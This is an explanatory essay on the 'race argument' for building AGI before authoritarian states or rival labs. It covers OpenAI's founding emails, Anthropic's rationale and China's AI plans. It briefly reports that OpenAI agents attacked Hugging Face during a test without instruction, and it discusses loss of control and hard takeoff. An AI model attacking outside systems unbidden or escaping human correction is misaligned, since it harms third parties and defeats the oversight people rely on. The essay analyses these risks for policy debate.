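# Would AGI built first by a single state harm personal freedom? The race argument behind the founding of AI labs

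## The race argument and its six premises

According to the race argument, people who care about freedom and safety should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a worse actor does, because whoever builds it first could impose its values on everyone else for a very long time. This reasoning helped motivate the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, and members of the United States government now apply a version of it to China. Its proponents most fear that an authoritarian state will have AGI when nobody else does.

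### The terms

AGI is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, at least as well as they do it. Cognitive work includes research, programming, planning and persuasion, but not physical work such as laying bricks. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 contributing experts, requires human-level performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) has the strictest definition, which requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field and be able to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. The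 choice of definition matters because the race argument is about power, and a system could do most office work well and still be of little use for subduing a rival state.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Much of the writing on the race is about something between AGI and superintelligence. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei has set out more of the race argument in writing than any other head of a frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability of the day).

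Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good. A perfectly aligned AGI controlled by a dictator would carry out the dictator's wishes more faithfully than any secret police. Loss of control is the outcome in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, so nobody, including a dictator, gets what they wanted.

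Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing some or all of the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the term to any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, which a company can already measure internally. Other writers reserve it for AI that builds its successors with no human help.

### The argument in full

In the six premises below, "we" stands for whoever is making the argument.

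1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. The first builder (the company, state or coalition that first has working AGI under its control) would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. It could use that advantage to entrench its values, making them very hard to remove.
4. If the first builder were a single state, above all an authoritarian one, personal freedom would suffer for a long time.
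5. We would be a better first builder than whoever would otherwise come first.
6. Our joining improves the expected outcome by more than it worsens it through added speed.

So we should build.

Amodei's January essay contains a version of most of these premises. On premise 1, he writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. "Nearly" implies that if one company held back, powerful AI would arrive slightly later, and how much that delay matters is part of the dispute.

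To support premise 2, he says that a country without powerful AI, facing one whose military has it, would be like mice at war with humans. Recursive self-improvement might keep the gap from closing. If each generation of AI helps to design the next, the leader may pull further ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls superiority on this scale a decisive strategic advantage.

Premise 3, entrenchment, rests on the autocrat's current need for soldiers, police officers and clerks, some of whom balk at his orders. AI systems that do their jobs might not. Amodei therefore expects AI-enabled autocracies to be extremely hard to reform or overthrow, and he concludes that one able to defeat other countries could become a global totalitarian dictatorship. He also points out that the harm to freedom in premise 4 doesn't require a single winner, since several powers, none able to defeat the others, could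 each use AI to repress their own people.

Anthropic states premise 5 most plainly in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its AI model Claude to have. It calls its own existence a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. But the better builder's values only count if its AGI does what the builder wants, so it matters much less who builds AGI first if nobody can align it. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

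Premise 6 carries most of the weight, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the worse actor builds AGI first if we stay out, and *p*₁ the chance if we join. Let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the chances of loss of control in the same two cases. Write *H* for how much worse the world would be with the rival first than with us first, and *L* for the harm of losing control. Treating the two disasters as separate, and leaving all other effects aside, joining is the better choice when

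(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new lab's entry cuts the chance of an authoritarian state coming first from 30 to 20 per cent, but the added speed raises the chance of loss of control from 10 to 15 per cent. The lab should enter if the two outcomes are equally bad, but stay out if loss of control is more than twice as bad. Premises 2 to 5 bear on the size of *H*, but they cannot settle the inequality, however large *H* is, because they don't address how joining changes the two probabilities. Nobody has measured those probabilities, and people on both sides are mostly arguing from judgement.

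Joining the race can also help in a way that doesn't depend on being first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic was founded on the theory that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. It would do this through what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which one lab's safety practices put pressure on the others to match them. He says explicitly that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In terms of the inequality, he claims that a careful lab's entry can make *r*₁ smaller than *r*₀. He also grants that the method works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which pushes *r*₁ back up.

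### Two claims that are often run together

Premises 2 to 4 describe the danger that a state with sole control of AGI would threaten personal freedom. The conclusion is advice to join the race. That advice also depends on premise 1 (someone will build it anyway), premise 5 (we would be better) and premise 6 (our joining helps more than it hurts). Because the danger is more vivid than these three premises, it is easy to feel that anyone who takes it seriously has already accepted the advice.

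An engineer might be convinced that a government with sole control of AGI could crush all opposition for generations. She might still turn down a job at a new lab whose founders want to build AGI before that government does. She thinks another well-funded competitor will make every existing lab hurry, the government will copy or steal much of what the new lab finds, and alignment research will lose years it needs. She fully accepts premises 2 to 4 but rejects premise 6. Her position is consistent, and the founders cannot change her mind by describing the dictatorship in more detail.

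Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in much the same way about states. They define racing as making decisions about frontier AI mainly in order to reach AGI before others, and they say the case for it rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some rival is racing or probably will. They suggest that someone who holds these views sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, although both would do better by cooperating. In their example, two powers get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each power therefore scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so both race and get 2 points each when they could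 have had 3.

The two authors first grant all four assumptions for the sake of argument, and conclude that racing is a bad idea even for the likely winner, because speed raises the risk of losing control of the system and a rival who expects to be dominated has a reason to start a war before that happens. Later in the paper they question whether AGI would bring complete domination and whether the rivals are really racing, but this first argument does not depend on those doubts.

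They argue against racing out of national self-interest. They note that a moral case for racing would also have to assume that victory for this particular actor would be much better for the world. To justify racing, self-described defenders of freedom need this assumption, which is premise 5.

### Who "we" and "they" are

Very different speakers use the same six premises. In Anthropic's "calculated bet," a company is talking about other companies, and "they" are developers less focused on safety. The fear can also be about one person. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* discusses the worry, found in the emails of OpenAI's founders, that Elon Musk could become a dictator if he controlled the company that controlled AGI.

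In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names a different opponent when he explains why Anthropic builds AI. He writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. In this version a company races against a state, while government officials describe a race between countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if they pulled ahead on AI "nothing else matters", Axios reported. President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

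Evidence for one version does not carry over to another. Premise 4 is about states, so it lends little support to a lab whose only real rival is another lab, unless the rival's chief executive could come to rule like a state. Premise 5 also changes its meaning. It depends on safety practices and on who can overrule the chief executive when the rivals are companies, and on courts, elections and a free press when they are countries. A speaker can slip from one version to another without noticing. Even if the United States should stay ahead of China, it does not follow that it needed another frontier lab when it already had several. The founders of such a lab would have to show what their entry added.

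Sometimes "we" are among the suspects too. Amodei ranks the actors he fears will misuse AI, and after the Chinese Communist Party he lists democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, his own industry. He still supports arming democracies with AI, within limits.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

For most of its history the race argument concerned a technology that did not exist. By the autumn of 2026 the leading labs were reporting that AI does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded in 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training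 runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reported the company's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship September release, credited people with every central idea they named.

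An outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points the same way. METR spent 11 weeks on confidential research, interviews and data about unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself, though it called that figure uncertain, and judged that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the essential stages of training without people. This is some way short of full recursive self-improvement, but it makes premise 2 harder to dismiss, since a runaway lead would have to begin with this kind of acceleration.

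The same acceleration makes moving fast riskier. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in which they had not been told to do so. Two months later, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that week and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

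Amodei's position changed during the year. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, and allowed only for a slight moderation with export controls in place. In September he wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. He still held the race argument's central fear. In November he asked for a slowdown and wrote in the same paragraph, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Bessent starts from the same fear but concludes that the United States cannot slow down at all.

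## How the argument led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders worked out much of the race argument in private emails that became public after Elon Musk sued the company in 2024. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and contributed about $38 million to it. Court documents contain years of his correspondence with Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI published more of the correspondence in its own defence. The collection is incomplete because each side released what helped its case and blacked out some passages. But the founders wrote these emails years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence of what they believed than anything they said in court.

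### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as saying that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI lab under Demis Hassabis, the year before, which made it the obvious company to worry about. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would earn start-up-sized rewards if it worked.

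Altman stated Premise 1 (someone will build AGI whether or not we do) and the conclusion in full, but gave very little reasoning to connect them. He didn't say what Google would do with AGI, why a new lab would do better, or whether a well-funded competitor might make Google hurry. Musk later gave one reason for the distrust of Google when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had not seemed to him to take AI safety seriously enough.

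Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He described this as the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. The following March, Brockman wrote in a draft answer for a journalist that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. On this view, a balance of power keeps people free, whatever the character of the strongest party.

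The June plan also contained nearly the opposite arrangement. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Neither of them mentioned that the goal of being first is in tension with the goal of spreading power. The first lab to build general AI has, at least for a while, the kind of power that its founders wanted nobody to have, and everyone else depends on the lab to give that power away.

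The word "liberty" first appeared in the argument in December, when Musk drafted an opening paragraph for the public announcement. He wrote that OpenAI would spread AI technology as broadly as possible, as an extension of "all individual human wills", so that "in the spirit of liberty" the technology's power would not become too concentrated. An hour later Altman sent back his own version. He kept the reference to liberty and the aim of broad distribution, and wrote that AI should not be concentrated "in the hands of the few".

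Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral party and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But it was already competing with DeepMind for staff on 11 December, the day it was announced. Altman warned Musk that day that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. According to Brockman, the founding staff each got an extra $100,000 the next day.

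By February 2016 Musk was treating DeepMind as an opponent that might soon win. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published in a timeline of its dispute with him, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years, and advised that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This may be prudent advice for a single company, but if every lab follows it, they all race against rivals they believe are faster than they really are. Three days later, while discussing salaries with Brockman, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence that Hassabis held this philosophy.

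### The objection to openness

The founders heard a serious objection to their plan within a month of the launch. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a correspondent who argued that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The correspondent cited *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, published on 17 December, six days after OpenAI's announcement.

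Alexander's worry, as Sutskever summarised it for the others, applies if there is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to respond, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Under those conditions, a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one.

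A hard takeoff rules out Brockman's balance of power, which needs many systems of similar strength at the same time. Suppose two groups start from the same published research. One spends two years making its system safe, while the other switches its system on without that work. The careless group finishes first, and after a hard takeoff the careful group's system arrives too late to restrain the careless group's.

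Sutskever did not dispute this. He replied that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

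This is a reasonable answer to Alexander, but it undercuts what the founders had said about liberty. Outsiders with enough hardware don't need to trust a lab that publishes its research, because they can copy its systems, but once the lab keeps the science to itself, they depend on its promise to share the benefits. The case for freedom then rests entirely on premise 5 (we would be a better first builder than whoever would otherwise come first). OpenAI disclosed a milder version of this change of mind in 2018, when it announced that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

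### An "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 the founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In July Sutskever estimated that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware, and wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A charity was unlikely to raise that much, so the four men began negotiating over a for-profit company and who would run it.

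According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In a slightly softer email of 13 September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and that he would have about 25 per cent of the influence on an eventual board of sixteen. This did not reassure Brockman and Sutskever. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, had already told Musk that their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

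On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and for that reason thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him.

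Brockman and Sutskever objected that Musk, the colleague who had complained most about DeepMind ruling the world, would be able to establish a dictatorship himself. They did not accuse him of planning one, but they objected that everyone else's freedom would depend on his choosing not to. This matches the standard that political philosophers call non-domination, under which people are unfree when someone has unchecked power over them, even if he never uses it. The standard is hard to meet for anyone who offers good intentions as a reason to build AGI first.

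They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that they had not seriously thought about what would happen if they succeeded, because doing so had seemed "so hubristic", and that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Almost two years after the launch, two founders of a lab meant to keep AGI out of the wrong hands were acknowledging that they had been careless about who would end up controlling it.

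Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

Shortly before Musk left OpenAI, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, raised the central problem with premise 6 (our joining improves the outcome by more than the added speed worsens it). He wrote in an email that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it at far greater scale. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and called it exactly right. He concluded that OpenAI should join Tesla and raise more money, although he thought the chance of ever becoming a counterweight to Google was small. Karpathy's argument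 could also be a reason for OpenAI to stop its work, or at least stop publishing.

The dispute reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity and had enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers said he was trying to sabotage a competitor. They argued that Musk had known about the move towards a for-profit since at least 2017 and had even pushed for it, registering a company for the purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyers challenged Altman's honesty. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that they confronted him with testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that he would tell one person one thing and another person the complete opposite. Altman said he had not seen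 her testimony.

On 18 May, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He was right that the jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the original mission, so the verdict is no evidence either way about their motives.

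Testimony from business rivals with billions of dollars at stake is weak evidence too. The 2017 emails are stronger evidence. In one message, Brockman and Sutskever wrote about both their fear of a dictatorship and their hope of getting rich. Profiting from an argument doesn't make it wrong, but premise 5 is a claim about the people who make the argument, so their motives bear directly on whether that premise is true.

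### The promise to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with a remedy for races between well-meaning labs. The company feared late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

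If one of two careful labs has a 60 per cent chance of reaching AGI within two years, the trailing lab would normally be tempted to cut its safety testing to catch up, and the leader would then feel pressure to cut its own. If the trailing lab has promised to help instead, the leader can take its time and gains a second team of researchers to check its work.

The promise has limits. OpenAI alone judges whether another project shares its values and how near to AGI it is, and the wording ("typical", "might") leaves room for argument about when the promise takes effect. It does not apply while OpenAI is in front. It also does not apply when the leader is a company or government that OpenAI distrusts, which is the situation the race argument is about. OpenAI therefore planned to keep pace with the leading developers unless a project it trusted came close to AGI first. It said in the same document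 that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

For a time, the promise had some force. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement in which the company said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got less or nothing. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their own financial interests.

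It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside and help a competitor still stands. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but in April the company had published a new set of principles that, as Euronews (2026) pointed out, does not mention stepping aside. In that document, *Our principles*, OpenAI instead acknowledges being "a much larger force in the world" than a few years earlier and promises to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by "five core principles", meaning the new ones.

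The wording of OpenAI's mission attracted more attention, but it is a poorer guide. Gioino (2026) reported that the company removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit, leaving only the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The 2018 Charter stated the mission in almost the same words. The Charter was more than a slogan because it followed that sentence with a list of commitments, the most specific of which was the promise to step aside.

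### How China took Google's place

In the emails of 2015 and 2016, the feared ruler is always a company or the man who runs it. China first comes up on 21 July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news story about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed "100%" and outlined a path from a non-profit to a for-profit to a "Government project", writing "when: ??" beside the last stage.

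Musk feared that China would get AGI by stealing OpenAI's work, rather than by building it unaided. If a rival can steal whatever a lab develops, the lab has a reason to guard its research or do less of it, and building faster may only give the rival the technology sooner. This first mention of China therefore supports the race argument less than it seems to. China also didn't immediately replace DeepMind as the feared rival, since Hassabis was still the potential dictator in the email of September 2017.

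Altman apparently made a stronger claim to the American government in the same year. According to a New Yorker report cited in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), he told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and used this to argue for public funding. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch". Altman made the claim repeatedly, according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*.

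The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI's executives had considered a "countries plan" to raise money from several governments at once. Futurism quotes Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, describing it as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation needed to fund OpenAI, so that refusing became "kind of dangerous". That is, each government would pay because it feared that the others would. OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* includes a milder account, in which the discussions were about frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations". It adds that The New Yorker had reviewed documents from the time and maintained that the plan was real and popular with executives.

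All of these articles go back to one investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, so they don't confirm one another. The "country plan" comes up as a national security concern in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), an interview with the two reporters. If their reporting is right, OpenAI asked for money when it made its early appeals to a race between states, and it offered no evidence in China's case. That is a good reason to ask for evidence whenever a company that stands to gain claims there is a race, though it doesn't settle whether China is racing now.

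The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) dates the public version of the argument to the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when American technologists and policymakers began to describe the United States and China as locked in an escalating race to AGI. The article calls this narrative powerful but misleading. By December 2024, OpenAI was using a national version of the argument even against Musk, an American competitor, writing in its timeline of their dispute that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

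Over roughly a decade, people feared at different times that Google, Hassabis, Musk or the Chinese state would build AGI first, and each time those who were afraid concluded that they should build it themselves. The emails contain support for two explanations. One is that sole control of AGI would be dangerous in anyone's hands, as Brockman and Sutskever believed. Another is that these people wanted to build AGI anyway and identified an opponent afterwards.

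### Why Anthropic's founders left to build their own

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, including Clark, to found Anthropic. Amodei explained the reasoning behind the company in November 2026. He was looking back six years and defending a business he leads, so his account is less direct evidence of motives than the OpenAI emails are.

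He had joined the field in 2014 hoping that AI would speed up medical research, but as he came to see the risks, he questioned whether to work in it at all. He recalls that people around him thought building AI carried a fixed probability of disaster. He came to think that the probability depends on how developers train and test a system, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a careful new lab can reduce the danger for everyone, provided that other labs adopt its practices.

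Amodei calls the spread of responsible practices between AI companies a race to the top. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. In his most concrete example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he says, the other companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says that customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. These are his own observations, and he gives no figures.

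Nearly everything in OpenAI's early emails concerns who builds AGI first, which the *p* terms represent in the inequality behind premise 6. Altman's 2015 proposal was pointless unless the new lab beat Google. Amodei's theory is about *r*, the chance of losing control, and it implies that Anthropic can do some good even if it comes second. This is why he can deny that a race to the top is a race to be first.

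Anthropic's founders left OpenAI but kept the belief, which OpenAI had argued for in its Charter, that a lab must be at the cutting edge to have any influence over how AGI turns out. They differed from OpenAI on how to use that position and when to stop. OpenAI promised to stop if a trustworthy competitor was about to succeed, whereas Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. His condition doesn't depend on who is ahead, but, as with OpenAI's, the company itself decides when it has been met.

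In Amodei's account, coming first matters again when the rivals are authoritarian states rather than companies. The race to the top works because recruits can turn down one company for another and customers can take their business elsewhere. An authoritarian government's military programme faces hardly any of that pressure, so the race to the top offers little help against it. Anthropic therefore has one argument for being at the frontier among companies, where a good example might be enough, and another for staying ahead of authoritarian states, where it matters who gets there first. A person could accept either argument and reject the other. Whether Anthropic's example has reduced the risk by more than its presence has sped up the race is a separate, harder question.

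Two other participants in the 2017 emails later started their own labs for similar reasons. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and presented it as a third option beside Google and OpenAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which set out to build a single product, safe superintelligence.

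## Would someone else build AGI anyway?

Premise 1 (someone will build AGI whether or not we do) sounds like a single claim, but people who rely on it may mean any of these:

- Somebody will build AGI eventually.
- A particular rival will build it soon.
- Our own restraint would make no difference to when it arrives.

Most of the evidence people offer supports the claim that AGI will arrive eventually, but the race argument also needs the other two claims. Someone who is sure only that AGI will exist by 2100 has no reason to hurry in 2026, and might prefer to spend the decades before then on alignment. To conclude that she should build now, she must also think a worse actor is close to succeeding, because that determines *p*₀, the chance that the worse actor comes first if she stays out. And she must think her joining brings AGI forward by very little, because losing that time is a large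 part of what makes loss of control more likely.

These two beliefs are hard to hold together. Suppose the feared rival would finish in 2034 and we finish in 2031. We beat the rival, but we also remove three years in which people could have worked on safety. Our entry leaves the date unchanged only if someone else would have finished in 2031 without us. In that case we displace that builder, so we need to be better than them, not just better than the rival we feared. An American lab that joins a field with several strong American labs is mostly in this position.

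### The case that nobody can stop it

Altman and Amodei have both said that AI cannot be stopped, and there is a good case for this as far as it goes. It starts from the number of builders. Imagine ten capable labs, each with a 90 per cent chance of deciding to hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so it is likely that at least one carries on. (Labs don't really decide independently. A law or a frightening accident could stop several at once.)

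Commercial incentives make labs even less likely to hold back. Each step towards AGI is also a product that customers will pay for, so a lab that stops gives up income as well as the chance to build AGI. According to HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線*, OpenAI said that pausing the training of its most capable models in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Costs are also falling. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years, and many others become able to afford work that only a giant company can afford today.

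I find nothing in these points to support the claim that restraint makes no difference.

Someone else would probably keep working on AGI, but not at the same speed. Costs fall partly because others copy the leading labs' research, so they would probably fall more slowly if those labs did less of it. OpenAI's position also implies that there is a choice. In the essay that HK01 describes, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future to build it.

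### Technologies that people held back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes the best-known case against the view that AGI is inevitable. Grace wrote that people who feared AI had put great effort into making dangerous systems safe, but had hardly considered trying to get people to hold off building them. Many thought this was hopeless. Grace replied that people slow technologies down all the time, whether or not they mean to. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning, biological weapons and a good deal of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban may well have been a mistake, but it supports her point that people can hold back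 even very valuable technologies.

Some of these examples apply to AI better than others. AI offers large profits soon and possibly military power, and the states developing it distrust one another. The strep A vaccine is a poor match, since no government feared that a rival would get it first. Nuclear power is closer because it was worth a lot of money, and several countries still gave it up. But others kept building reactors, and the countries that stopped could burn coal and gas instead.

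Grace's most interesting example is the genetic modification of human embryos, which countries barely pursue even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. China imprisoned its own scientist, He Jiankui, after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, though no treaty required it to. On the other hand, any national advantage from edited babies would take a generation to appear, and nobody expected to earn billions along the way.

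The nearest precedent for a pause on safety grounds is the one in recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments, and they resumed work under agreed rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. They were a small community that depended largely on public grants, which made agreement much easier than it would be among AI companies.

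Biological weapons are the closest match for rivalry between great powers, and they show that one power's restraint may not stop another. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons but then secretly ran an enormous programme. American restraint did not prove disastrous, but that may be because, as Grace concedes, these weapons aren't very useful.

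Her examples are good evidence that people can delay a valuable technology by years or decades. But none of them involves a technology that is both highly profitable and one that governments think could decide who rules the world, so they are much weaker evidence that a state would hold back if it expected AGI to bring it supremacy. Whether someone else would build AGI anyway therefore depends heavily on what China's leaders expect from it.

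### Whether China is racing to AGI

In 2017, China's State Council issued the plan that worried Musk, which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined work at about 30 Chinese organisations in fields named in the plan, including brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* reports that China views this research as moving towards general AI. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, developers in that city expect AGI to emerge from systems that learn from the whole range of human activity rather than from the web, and that keep improving as people use them.

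Chinese officials also describe AI as a contest. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called it the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, by the head of a state research academy (Yu, 2026), relays Xi Jinping's view that speeding up AI development is a strategic question for China. It appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal.

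But a country can want to lead in AI without trying to be first to AGI, and China's best-known numerical targets concern how widely people use the technology. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in another Party magazine, described AI as a new tool of production and not a mind. Yang thought China's strengths were its electricity supply, its factories and the huge number of places where it can use AI. He hoped these would free it from the Western habit of adding ever more computing power, which would be unusual advice for a country racing to build AGI.

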